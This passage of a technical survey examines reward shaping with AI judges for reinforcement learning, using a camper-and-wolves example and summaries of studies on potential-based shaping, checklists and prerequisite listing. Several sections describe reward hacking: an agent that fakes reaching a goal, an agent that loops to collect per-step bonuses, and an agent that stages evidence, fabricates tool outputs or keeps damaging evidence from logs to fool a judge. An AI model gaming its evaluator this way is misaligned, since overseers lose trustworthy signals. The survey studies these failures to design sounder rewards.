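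The camper has the same problem if the judge gives 0.9 to a dramatic death and 0.1 to a quiet morning. The fatal trip then gets 0.9 and the surviving trip gets 0.1 + w, so w must exceed 0.8 for the surviving trip to score higher. The zero is also necessary when an attempt stops only because it reached a step limit.

Grześ points out that dropping the last shaping reward is not enough, because the potential of the state just before the end then remains in the total. *AtomicRL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, drops the shaping reward this way at final steps and time-outs. Under this rule, the camper would get 0.8 more reward for ending the day with a fight than for ending it at the fire, although the environment reward doesn't depend on the order. *AtomicRL* also anneals the weight of the shaping term during training, which limits the effect. *Event2Reward* (2026) avoids the problem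 by setting the potential to zero in final states.

Leaving γ out of the formula causes a different error. With the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and a final potential of zero, the discounted total is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The agent now earns a small reward for every step it spends in a high-scoring state. If γ is 0.9 and the survival reward arrives at the end of the night, the camper again needs a minimum weight, this time about 0.42. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "semantic trap" to describe how naively added progress rewards can lead an agent to prefer intermediate steps over completing the task.

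### VLM-PBRS: a small vision-language model as the judge

Since errors in the potential can't change the best policy, a designer can use a judge too unreliable to provide the reward itself. Müller and Kudenko tested this in 2026 with a system called VLM-PBRS. After an initial exploration phase, the system draws 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience every 4,000 steps. A vision-language model receives each pair with a short goal, such as "Open a drawer," and instructions to describe what the images have in common, how they differ with respect to the goal, and which one is closer to achieving it.

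A preference model learns from these labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. The system maps the model's output to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 to get the potential. In final states, the potential is zero. Multiplying by 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so reaching the goal still gives a positive reward even though the potential drops to zero.

The potential changes whenever the preference model learns from new labels. The shaping rewards still cancel if the value added on entering a state equals the value subtracted on leaving it. VLM-PBRS recomputes the shaping rewards for all stored experience after each update, so both values come from the same version of the potential. However, Müller and Kudenko warn that frequent changes in the reward may slow convergence.

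They tested the system on seven simulated robot tasks, where the environment gave a reward of 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position. The judge was Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for the first four tasks in the table and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for the rest. To measure label accuracy, they took 100 images per task from expert runs and had the judge compare every pair in both orders. A judge that always picked the first image would be right 49.5% of the time.

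| Task | Correct labels | Labels favoring the second image |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | 81% |
| Open a window | 54.7% | 94% |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | 93% |
| Open a door | 48.5% | 89% |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | 40% |
| Turn a burner knob | 70.2% | 41% |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | 56% |

Even with these labels, shaping led to faster learning than the environment reward alone did on five tasks, and slightly better learning on the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance. On the button task, shaping also beat a hand-written reward that used the exact positions of the robot and objects.

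Müller and Kudenko compared this with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns a reward from the same kind of labels. They added its learned reward directly to the environment's reward. The direct sum did about as well as shaping on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. With the chance-level labels, shaping never did worse than training on the environment reward alone, whereas the direct sum did.

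None of these tasks compares dramatic events with routine ones, and Ovis2's preference for the second image depends on the order of the images, not on how dramatic they are. Another test, on the door task, comes closer to simulating a bias toward dramatic events. Müller and Kudenko replaced the judge with labels computed from the true positions, then flipped a chosen share of them at random. When they flipped every label, the potential was highest where the agent had made the least progress, so the error was as consistent as such a bias would be.

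When fewer than half the labels were correct, the agents tended to do worse early in training than agents with the environment reward alone. They still learned to open the door, even when every label was wrong. Learning speed began to improve at 60% label accuracy.

Wrong labels slow learning because the agent reacts to each shaping reward as it arrives. If the labels are reversed, moving away from the door raises the potential, so the agent tends to move away early in training. But this doesn't increase the attempt's total reward, because the shaping rewards cancel out by the end. Once random exploration has opened the door a few times, the agent can learn from the environment reward, since only that reward changes an attempt's total.

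Over the whole of training, even the agents with reversed labels did better than those without shaping. Müller and Kudenko tentatively attribute this to more efficient exploration. An improvement over the environment reward alone is therefore not enough to show that the judge understood the task.

### Shaping toward a list of subgoals

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies shaping to agents that follow a plan. A language model splits the task into subgoals, and a checker moves the agent to the next subgoal when the current one, g, is complete. The language model also rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing g. The potential Φ(s, g) is this rating times a constant c. The paper includes a proof that the best policies stay the same even if the ratings are arbitrarily wrong.

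As written, the argument works only while the subgoal stays the same, because their shaping reward, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), uses the old subgoal for both states. Suppose the agent completes g in state s′ and moves on to subgoal h. Entering s′ adds a potential near c because g is complete, but leaving s′ subtracts Φ(s′, h), which may be near zero because the agent has only begun h. The agent keeps almost c for each subgoal it completes, so a plan with many wolf fights would still reward the agent for fighting wolves. Using the new subgoal for the new state, γΦ(s′, h) − Φ(s, g), restores the cancellation.

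Hounwanou and colleagues also checked the result numerically on a task with three states, using four potentials, one of them with values 10 to 20 times the environment reward. The best policy was the same each time. However, their results show that the final potential was not always zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, the best policy's value fell from 0.90 to 0.71, which equals 0.90 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is γ² times the final potential. If the final potential had been zero, the value would have been −0.10. The nonzero final potential did not change the best policy in their tests, but a final potential of −2 would have made it better to loop forever than to finish.

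There is no evidence yet on how the framework affects learning speed. In its only training experiment, a small grid world with a key and a door, Hounwanou and colleagues switched the shaping off because rating every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. Over three short runs each, the agent with subgoals succeeded 9.3% of the time and a standard agent 28.1%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The agent with subgoals never got past its first subgoal, because the checker looked for phrases such as "pick up X" and the model wrote subgoals such as "Move down to reach the wall".

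### Milestone bonuses and per-step bonuses

The reward code that language models write often consists of simple bonuses. The agent receives a milestone bonus once per attempt, for example when it first picks up a key, and a per-step bonus on every step that meets some condition.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied reward programs that language models wrote for grid worlds. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program that gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this failure reward flooding.

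Across ten runs on this task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with the environment reward alone and 58.3% with the model's first draft of the reward code. After up to three revisions based on short training runs, they succeeded 97.6% of the time. Much of the improvement may come from a list of common errors included in the revision prompt. When the model was also given this list for the first draft, no advantage from revising remained significant after statistical correction.

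Milestones limit the damage a skewed score can do. If the camper gets 0.9 for its first fight and 0.1 for its first turn at the fire, its bonuses can't total more than 1.0, however long the trip is. A camper that survives can collect both bonuses, so surviving earns the higher total reward at any positive weight.

Wang and colleagues note that a milestone can still change the best policy. Suppose one fight takes so long that the camper can't tend the fire enough afterward. The fatal trip can then earn 0.9 and the surviving trip 0.1 + w, so the surviving trip scores higher only if w exceeds 0.8. Potential-based shaping would subtract the 0.9 at the end of the trip.

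*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, combines the two approaches. It rewards progress with potentials, each capped at 1, and gives a one-time bonus for each completed stage. The bulb stays in its socket once fitted, so a bonus at every step would reward the robot for waiting until time ran out instead of finishing the task.

### Starting values instead of rewards

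Many learning algorithms store Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for these algorithms, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting Q-values and then training on the environment reward alone. Given the same experience, both learners make the same updates and, under the usual selection rules, choose actions with the same probabilities. The judge's score therefore serves as an initial estimate, which the learner later corrects from experience.

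Q-shaping supplies the guess directly. Wu (2024), in *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, had GPT-4o write code that gives positive Q-values to helpful actions and zero or negative ones to unhelpful actions. The agent trained on these values early, then continued with ordinary learning. Across 20 simulated tasks, it learned an average of 16.87% more efficiently than the best standard algorithm for each task.

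On four robot tasks, Q-shaping's peak performance was on average 253.8% higher than that of the better of two methods that use a language model to write reward code. The comparison favored Q-shaping because Wu started 20 agents, discarded the weaker half early, and limited Eureka, one of the two other methods, to one round of search.

Wu argues that wrong starting values disappear with training, but the theorem concerns the best policy for the experience the agent has collected. Suppose a camper starts with estimates of 0.9 for fighting and −0.1 for tending the fire. After enough deaths, its estimate for fighting falls toward 0, which is still above −0.1, so it keeps fighting. Only random exploration would lead it to try tending the fire.

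### What the guarantee does not cover

Potential-based shaping preserves the environment reward's best policies even when that reward is wrong. If Motif had used it, hallucinating the Oracle would still have counted as finding the Oracle. The judge also can't add a goal that the environment reward lacks. If the game score makes killing the pet the best policy, a judge that scores sparing it higher can't change that. Müller and Kudenko (2025) similarly argue in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the incentive to finish a task has to come from the original reward.

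The cancellation can also remove useful information. Some methods for training language-model agents compare the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts fail, potential-based shaping gives them equal totals, so the comparison doesn't distinguish a near miss from an attempt that was far from succeeding. *Tev* (2026) gives up the guarantee so that partial progress counts, but ensures that any attempt that passes the final check outscores any that fails.

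*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of the score in the total by applying an extra discount ρ. The score k steps ahead then counts with weight γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹. Its judges correctly picked the more advanced of two situations 92.5% of the time, and the method raised success rates in every configuration tested. But because part of the score remains, skew in the score affects the total again. With γ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and a final potential of zero, the camper's total has the same form as under the plain difference, so w again has to exceed about 0.42.

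The guarantee also doesn't cover what an agent learns in limited training. Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, which is the best guidance a state score can give. The agent learned quickly with starting Q-values of 0.01, but with starting values of −1 or 1 it did not converge within 100,000 steps.

They also point out that a small improvement can receive a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.99, raising the score from 0.500 to 0.504 gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.500, or about −0.001. Routine work could therefore be penalized if each step raises the judge's score only slightly.

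Wiewiora's equivalence suggests that undervaluing the fire does more harm than overvaluing the wolf. An agent that overestimates a state will visit it and correct the estimate, but it may stay away from a state it underestimates. Wiewiora notes that when starting values are below the true ones, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

The camper's shaping rewards favor fighting at every turn. On the first turn, fighting gives 0.9 and tending the fire gives 0.1. After a fight, fighting again gives 0 and switching to the fire gives −0.8. Suppose these rewards lead the camper to fight by default, except on one turn in ten, when it picks an action at random. It then tends the fire on 5% of its turns and survives about one attempt in a thousand, so it rarely receives the reward that would correct it. Without shaping, a camper that started by choosing each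 action with a coin toss would usually survive.

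## Asking the judge to list unstated prerequisites

Weights and shaping limit how much a skewed score affects the agent, but the judge still scores dealing with the wolf above tending the fire. Prerequisite listing tries to correct the score itself. A prerequisite is a condition that must hold for an action or outcome to count as success, whether or not the task description states it. Instructions, like other text, often omit such conditions. For example, "survive a night among wolves" mentions the wolves but not the firewood. The designer therefore has the judge list the missing conditions before it scores anything.

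The judge first reads the task description and lists what must be true for an attempt to succeed. It then checks each item against evidence from the attempt, such as captions, logs or screenshots, and answers yes or no. Finally, a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. The judge should write the list before reading the attempt, because otherwise it may well list what the attempt shows instead of what the task requires.

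### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Let sᵢ be 1 if item i holds and 0 if it doesn't. All-or-nothing scoring multiplies the answers, so one failed item makes the whole score zero:

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

Partial credit adds them, using item weights vᵢ that sum to 1:

S = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + vₘsₘ

Suppose the judge lists two items for the camper, fighting off a wolf and having a fire that lasts the night. A trip with ten fights meets only the first item, so it scores 0 under all-or-nothing scoring and 0.5 under partial credit with equal weights. A trip with six fights and four turns at the fire meets both items and scores 1 under either rule, so the trip the camper survives scores higher even without an environment reward. If the judge leaves out the fire, both trips score 1 under either rule. If the designer uses the list only to cancel the old scores of trips that fail an item, leaving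 out the fire keeps both old totals in place, and those favor the trip with ten fights.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the reward sparse again. If a task has eight prerequisites and the agent has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all eight in about one attempt in 256. Partial credit would also reward attempts that meet only some of the prerequisites.

However, partial credit can bring back the salience skew through the number of items. A judge that overemphasizes wolves might write one item for each of ten wolves and only one for the fire. With equal weights, ten fights then score 10/11, or 0.91, while six fights and a lasting fire score 7/11, or 0.64. The fire item would need more than four times the weight of each wolf item to reverse this. All-or-nothing scoring gives every possible trip a zero on the same list, because ten turns can't fit both ten fights and four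 turns at the fire.

A designer can combine the two rules by marking some items as essential. Failing an essential item makes the score zero, and the other items earn partial credit. If the fire is essential and each of the ten wolves is worth 0.1, ten fights score 0 and the best surviving trip scores 0.6. This works only if the judge lists the fire and recognizes that it is essential.

### Walking to the car wash

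In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and in a follow-up test only 5 of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials. As on the camping trip, a salient cue (the short distance) competes with an unstated prerequisite.

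*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to how often associations appear in training text. Text often links short distances with walking, and this association can outweigh the rarer one between a car wash and the need to bring a car. The paper's proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative strength of the two associations. On 500 everyday questions of this type, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. This explanation resembles reporting bias, but error rates alone can't show that frequency is the cause.

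*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred walking over driving on trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. The preference for walking faded with distance along similar curves for both destinations, and the prerequisite that the car be present shifted the curve toward driving by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the prerequisite as a requirement would have chosen driving to the car wash at every distance. The prerequisite acted instead like one term in a sum, which a strong enough cue could outweigh, just as the points for fighting outweigh survival when w is too small.

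A model that always recommends driving gets the car wash question right without accounting for the prerequisite. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by one small edit, and had human raters confirm that the edit reverses the better choice. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which is light enough to carry. They define selectivity as the probability of the cautious choice when the prerequisite applies minus its probability when the prerequisite is absent. A model whose answers don't depend on the prerequisite scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

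Selectivity ranged from 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 0.87 for the raters. All ten models assumed nonexistent prerequisites more often than they missed real ones. They made the cautious choice in 12 to 39% of trials where it was unnecessary, compared with 10% for the raters. Misses were concentrated in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. Models chose correctly in 73% of those trials and in 92 to 100% of trials with other kinds of prerequisite. A judge that writes its own list could make both errors, leaving out the fire and adding conditions that don't matter.

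### Whether listing helps

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested a prompt that has the model list preconditions before answering, using ten models and an earlier set of 100 scenarios. The first two columns of numbers give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the third gives their sum, which equals the change in selectivity. The last column gives the change in selectivity that Li, Zhang and colleagues found when they tested a similar prompt on four of these models, using their validated pairs.

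| Model | Prerequisite applies | Prerequisite absent | Selectivity | Selectivity, validated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +5.6 | −35.1 | −29.5 | +2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +8.9 | −39.9 | −31.0 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +6.1 | −53.4 | −47.3 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.4 | −40.4 | −40.0 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.2 | −27.9 | −25.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | +8.4 | −44.7 | −36.3 | −4.4 |
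| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.4 | −54.4 | −48.0 | −1.9 |
| Grok 4.2 | +5.7 | −56.6 | −50.9 | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.9 | −36.7 | −35.8 | not tested |
| Llama 4 | −1.8 | −33.6 | −35.4 | not tested |

In the earlier scenarios, listing prerequisites brought small gains where the prerequisite applied and large losses where it didn't. Models given the listing prompt mentioned the prerequisite in 90 to 96% of their answers, whether or not it was relevant. On the validated pairs, listing made little difference, and none of the four changes was significant after correcting for multiple tests.

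Differences in grading probably explain part of the disagreement. A single language model, Qwen3-32B, graded every answer in the earlier scenarios, while the newer study read the model's choice directly from a fixed answer format. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 as a grader on 480 responses whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions included the prerequisite, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where that prerequisite was absent. With neutral instructions, it graded all 480 responses correctly. The losses of 28 to 57 points may therefore be overstated, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

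That test of the grader matters for rewards because a judge with a list in its prompt may enforce an item that no longer applies. If the camper reaches a heated cabin, for example, the judge might still give a score of zero because there is no fire.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of damage. On an older 500-question benchmark, the listing prompt raised the share of questions that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten samples from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on questions where the prerequisite applied, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, so the overall improvement came from questions where the prerequisite was absent.

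### Knowing a prerequisite without using it

Models do much better when they are told the prerequisite. Li, Krishnan and Padman found that adding one sentence stating it raised accuracy across 14 models from 69–93% to 86–97%. They also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open-weight models to detect whether the prerequisite applied. The classifiers were 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B, though some of this accuracy may reflect differences in wording between the questions.

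They then copied activations from a prompt that stated the prerequisite into one that didn't. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly toward the correct answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. At least in these two models, the relevant information seems to be present but doesn't reliably affect the answer.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with images. They gave models 654 instructions that looked reasonable but had a hidden flaw, such as a missing object or an impossible goal. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the flaw in 31.5% of cases, and GPT-4o in 35.4%. When asked explicitly, for example whether the object was present, o3 answered correctly 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 65.1%.

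The explicit questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and these figures overstate the gap in knowledge. For contradictions within an image, GPT-4o did worse on the explicit question (28.7%) than on the implicit one (32.4%). Requiring the model to ask a clarifying question raised performance above 94% for o3 and above 96% for GPT-4o. But every instruction in the test had a flaw, so this result doesn't show how often the models would question a sound instruction.

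The order of reasoning and answer also matters. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested instructions that make the model state the situation and the task before it recommends an action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials of a follow-up check when the instructions were used alone in a ten-line prompt. When they were part of an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

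Jo attributes the failure to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer first. One response opened by recommending walking and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. This evidence comes from one question and one model, and the prompt did not ask for a list of prerequisites. Still, a judge's prompt can have the same fault if its output format puts the score before the list.

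All these studies test how models answer questions. None of them scored an agent's trajectory or trained an agent on the resulting scores. A judge's task is easier because it can read what happened instead of predicting it, but also harder because an agent in training will find any prerequisite the list leaves out.

### Checklists for web and tool-using agents

Several systems score agents with this kind of list, usually called a checklist. They show what such scores can achieve, although most list the steps of a task without specifically identifying unstated conditions.

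Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, trained a judge for agents that use websites. The judge writes a checklist of about three to five subgoals from the user's instruction. After each proposed action, it estimates whether every subgoal is complete, in progress or not met. The score is the average over the L items:

r = (1/L) × Σ [P(yes) + 0.5 × P(in progress)]

To train the judge, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists from the instruction and a human expert's successful attempt. They kept the items coarse, for example "filtering" instead of one item per filter, so that the judge would accept different ways of reaching the same goal.

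The agent proposed five actions at each step and took the one the judge scored highest. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, success on 165 web tasks rose from 23.6% without a judge to 34.6% with a trained one. Much of that gain came from the training. When an untrained GPT-4o-mini was the judge, success was 15.8% without a checklist and 24.2% with one, so the checklist stopped the untrained judge from lowering success but added little beyond that. Kim and colleagues did not train an agent on these scores.

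*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist as a training reward for agents that talk with users and call software tools. A language model writes yes-or-no items for each turn of a recorded conversation, based on what the assistant did. Each item has a pass condition, examples of failure, a weight, and a list of other items that must pass first. If a mandatory item fails, the conversation ends early. The reward for a turn is the total weight of the items that earn credit, and the reward for the conversation is the average over its turns.

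An item earns credit at the step where it first becomes true, but only if the items it depends on are already true. For the camper, suppose the wolf item depends on the fire item and each is worth 0.5. Ten fights then earn nothing, because the camper never had a fire. Four turns at the fire followed by six fights earn 1. A mistaken dependency can penalize a good plan, however. Six fights followed by four turns at the fire earn only 0.5, because the wolf item became true before the fire item did, even though the order makes no difference to survival.

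The agent, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 8,000 examples, scored 8, 10 and 12 points higher on three tool-use benchmarks than the same model after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate examples). Reinforcement learning with checklist rewards therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checklist. Zhang and colleagues also found that giving rewards at many separate steps could make training unstable, so they favor detailed checklist items but give rewards at few steps.

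### A reward based on necessary sub-goals

vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps, trained partly on hundreds of real phones. A judge decides which sub-goals a task requires and how many of them the agent reached. The reward for an attempt is

R = 0.5 × (N_done / N_nec) + 0.5 × (N_nec / T)

where N_nec is the number of necessary sub-goals, N_done is the number reached, and T is the number of steps. The first term rewards progress and the second discourages detours.

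If the judge counts both the wolf and the fire as necessary, ten fights score 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/10 = 0.35, and the surviving trip scores 0.60. If it leaves out the fire, the ten fights and the surviving trip both score 0.55. The formula itself also has a weakness, because its second term counts necessary sub-goals whether or not the agent reached them. As printed, an agent that gave up after two steps on a task with two sub-goals, without reaching either, would score 0.5, which is more than the 0.35 for ten fights.

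The researchers also had the judge check separate conditions, each tied to a particular screenshot, and pass an attempt only if all of them hold. Previously, the judge looked at the attempt as a whole and could pass it for meeting any one condition. Agents trained with the new judging succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.5% before.

The 4.9-point gain is the most direct evidence here that requiring every condition improves a reward. In the camper example, the old kind of rule could pass ten fights because of the wolves alone. But the new procedure also judged each attempt five times instead of once, so the gain reflects both stricter rules and less random error.

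### Checklists that allow the judge to abstain

A judge often lacks the evidence to decide a checklist item, so Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, let it answer "abstain". A language model writes the checklist from the task instruction and the program that officially tests the result. Each item must include an exact quotation from the instruction. A second model judges each item from the log of the attempt, using only tool outputs and file contents as evidence, not the agent's own claims. The score is the number of yes answers divided by the total number of yes and no answers.

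Qin and colleagues applied this checklist method to 4,455 attempts at computer tasks. They measured how often a randomly chosen passing attempt outscored a failing one, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. The checklist scored 0.689, and a single overall rating by the same judge scored 0.619. The 95% interval for the difference just included zero. Five general questions used for every task scored 0.613, which suggests that the items need to fit the task.

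Letting the judge abstain is fair to an agent whose log is incomplete, but it creates a loophole when the score is used as a reward. Suppose the camper fights ten times and the captions never mention the fire. The judge answers yes for the wolf and abstains on the fire, so the score is 1 out of 1. The fire is again left out of the score, even though it was on the list. Counting an abstention as a no would make the score 1 out of 2.

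In a version of the score that also included the official test result, counting abstentions as failures increased the average gap between passing and failing attempts from 0.338 to 0.445. Qin and colleagues kept the original rule because missing evidence doesn't prove failure. That rule is reasonable for an evaluation, but in training it would give the agent a reason to keep damaging evidence out of the log.

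Missing evidence is common. When Qin and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. In 58 of 74 usable pairs, the successful and unsuccessful attempts got the same score.

### Prerequisites missing from the list

The judge that undervalues the fire often writes the list of prerequisites too, so the list may also omit the fire. Adding more detail about the wolves would not fix that omission.

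The designer could take the list from the rules of the environment, such as a game's source code or a program's tests. Qin and colleagues could link 82% of their 713 items to an existing test. But if the designer can count the camper's turns at the fire, computing the reward in code is simpler and safer than using a judge. Giving the judge rules is more useful when the designer knows what must be true but can only observe it through images or text.

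If an attempt meets every item on the list and still fails, either the list is missing an item or the judge misread the evidence. In one run that Qin and colleagues describe, the log supported all nine items, yet the official test rejected the saved file. For the camper, if ten fights satisfied a list about wolves and ended in death, that would be enough to show that something is wrong. The designer can then give the judge trips that the camper survived and trips that ended in death, and have it propose what separates them.

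To list unstated prerequisites, the judge needs reliable outcomes for at least some attempts, and some of those attempts must succeed. If a camper always fights and fails the same way, the judge can't tell whether it lacked a fire, a tent or a weapon. vivo AI Lab uses a related procedure to evaluate its phone agent. When several judges disagree about an attempt, experts decide and use the case to clarify the judging rules. None of these studies tested a reward whose checklist came from failed attempts.

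### Invented prerequisites

A list can also include conditions that success doesn't require. Kim and colleagues list invented checklist items among the three most frequent sources of error in their system. Some checklists included a filtering step on websites that had no filter. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one such item gives every successful attempt a score of zero. Partial credit lowers the score less, but it still favors an agent that takes the unnecessary step.

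The camper's list includes an invented prerequisite, fighting off a wolf. A camper can survive without doing so by tending the fire on all ten turns, but that trip scores 0 under all-or-nothing scoring. When a model writes a list from one recorded success, it may similarly turn one person's route into a requirement.

A real prerequisite holds in every success, so the designer can disprove an invented one by finding a success without it. If the judge claims that the camper must fight at least five times, a camper that chooses by coin toss would soon produce a counterexample, because 386 of the 848 sequences in which the camper survives have fewer than five fights. A requirement to fight at least once would be much harder to disprove, since only one surviving sequence breaks it. The designer has to run this test before training on the list, because an agent that learns to satisfy an invented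 item stops producing the successes that would disprove it.

Requiring a quotation from the task description, as Qin and colleagues do, makes it harder for the model to invent items. But it also makes unstated prerequisites harder to include, because the description has no sentence about them. A quotation about surviving the night could support an item about the fire, but only if the model infers the connection.

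### Evidence produced for the judge

An agent in training can get credit for a prerequisite it hasn't met by making the judge believe it has. Suppose the judge checks the fire by looking at one image taken at dusk. The camper can fight nine times and then spend its last turn making a fire that is burning in the image but goes out during the night. The camper then dies, even though it met both items on the list. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive the judge, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

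Qin and colleagues warn that an agent could learn to fabricate tool outputs or imitate the wording of a checklist, and they advise against using their score as a training reward until someone has tested it on agents trained to maximize it. They did not measure such behavior, but they tested how well the judge detected false evidence. In 218 cases where the judge had answered yes, they replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but incorrect value, and it still answered yes in about 22% of them. Motif's hallucinating agent shows that an agent can learn to exploit such gaps even when the check is a program.

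Better evidence reduces the problem. The judge can ignore what the agent writes about itself, run a test on the finished result, or read the number of logs on the fire from the game state. Tying each item to a fixed screenshot, as vivo AI Lab does, stops the judge from accepting whichever image looks best, but the agent then only has to look right when that screenshot is taken.

A designer who doubts the judge's list can keep the environment reward and use the partial-credit score only as a shaping potential. Missing items, invented items and staged evidence would then, at worst, slow learning.

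## Counterfactual and contrastive questions to the judge

A list of prerequisites changes the judge's criteria. A designer can also keep the judge's instructions the same and have it score a second input that differs from the original in one known respect. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of that change. Let m(c) be the judge's score for caption c.

A baseline comparison subtracts the score of a neutral caption b, such as "a camper at a campsite":

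m(c) − m(b)

A rewording comparison scores the same events in vivid and in flat language, so that any difference comes from the wording:

m(c_vivid) − m(c_flat)

A deletion comparison asks how the attempt would have ended without the action at step t. Since the camper can't skip a turn, a default action takes the place of the real one, and the difference in outcome is the credit for the real one:

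E(τ) − E(τ with step t replaced)

### Comparing with a neutral baseline

Plain subtraction doesn't reduce salience skew. Subtracting a neutral caption's score of 0.05 leaves the fight at 0.85 and the turn at the fire at 0.05. They are still 0.8 apart, so the environment reward still needs a weight above 3.2. In tasks where attempts can end early, subtracting a constant at every step also changes how much the agent gains by lasting longer.

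Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used a baseline in a less obvious way. Their judge was CLIP, a model that scores images by embedding similarity. Let s, g and b be the vectors, scaled to length 1, for the current image, the goal text ("a humanoid robot kneeling") and the baseline text ("a humanoid robot"). Let L be the straight line through g and b. The reward is

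R(s) = 1 − ½‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on L closest to s. With α = 0, this equals the ordinary cosine similarity between image and goal. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line counts, so the reward ignores everything that doesn't separate the goal text from the baseline text, such as the color of the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues called this goal-baseline regularization, and found that most values of α between 0 and 1 worked better than either extreme.

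The evidence that the baseline helps is modest. It made the reward smoother in a task where a car climbs a hill, after the researchers added realistic textures. For the kneeling robot, it brought the reward closer to human labels, especially with smaller versions of CLIP. But the paper's main results, in which a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with 100% success, used α = 0, which removes the baseline.

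The projection also keeps whatever the goal text emphasizes. If the goal is "a camper surviving a night among wolves" and the baseline is "a camper at night", the main difference is the wolves, so the projection could keep the wolves and discard the fire.

Later systems chose other baselines. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, compared each image with the first image of the attempt:

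Φ(s) = 0.7 · sim(image, goal text) − 0.3 · sim(image, first image)

In six recorded robot episodes, with frames at 0, 33, 66 and 100% completion, this score rose as it should in 13 of 18 steps from one frame to the next. The figure was 12 of 18 for the best methods that captioned the images first. The comparison didn't include a version without the penalty, so it doesn't show what the baseline contributed.

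The score tracked large visible changes well, such as a drawer opening, but was noisy when the robot inserted a peg that took up about seven pixels of CLIP's input. Penalizing similarity to the first image favors visible change, but much routine work keeps things as they are. A well-tended camp looks much the same at dusk as at noon, so using the first image as a baseline could make the camper's skew worse.

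A contrasting pair of goals is more promising. *VLM-RL* (2024), a paper on simulated driving, rewards similarity to a positive text ("the road is clear with no car accidents") and subtracts similarity to a negative one about two cars colliding:

R(s) = 0.5 · sim(image, positive text) − 0.5 · sim(image, negative text)

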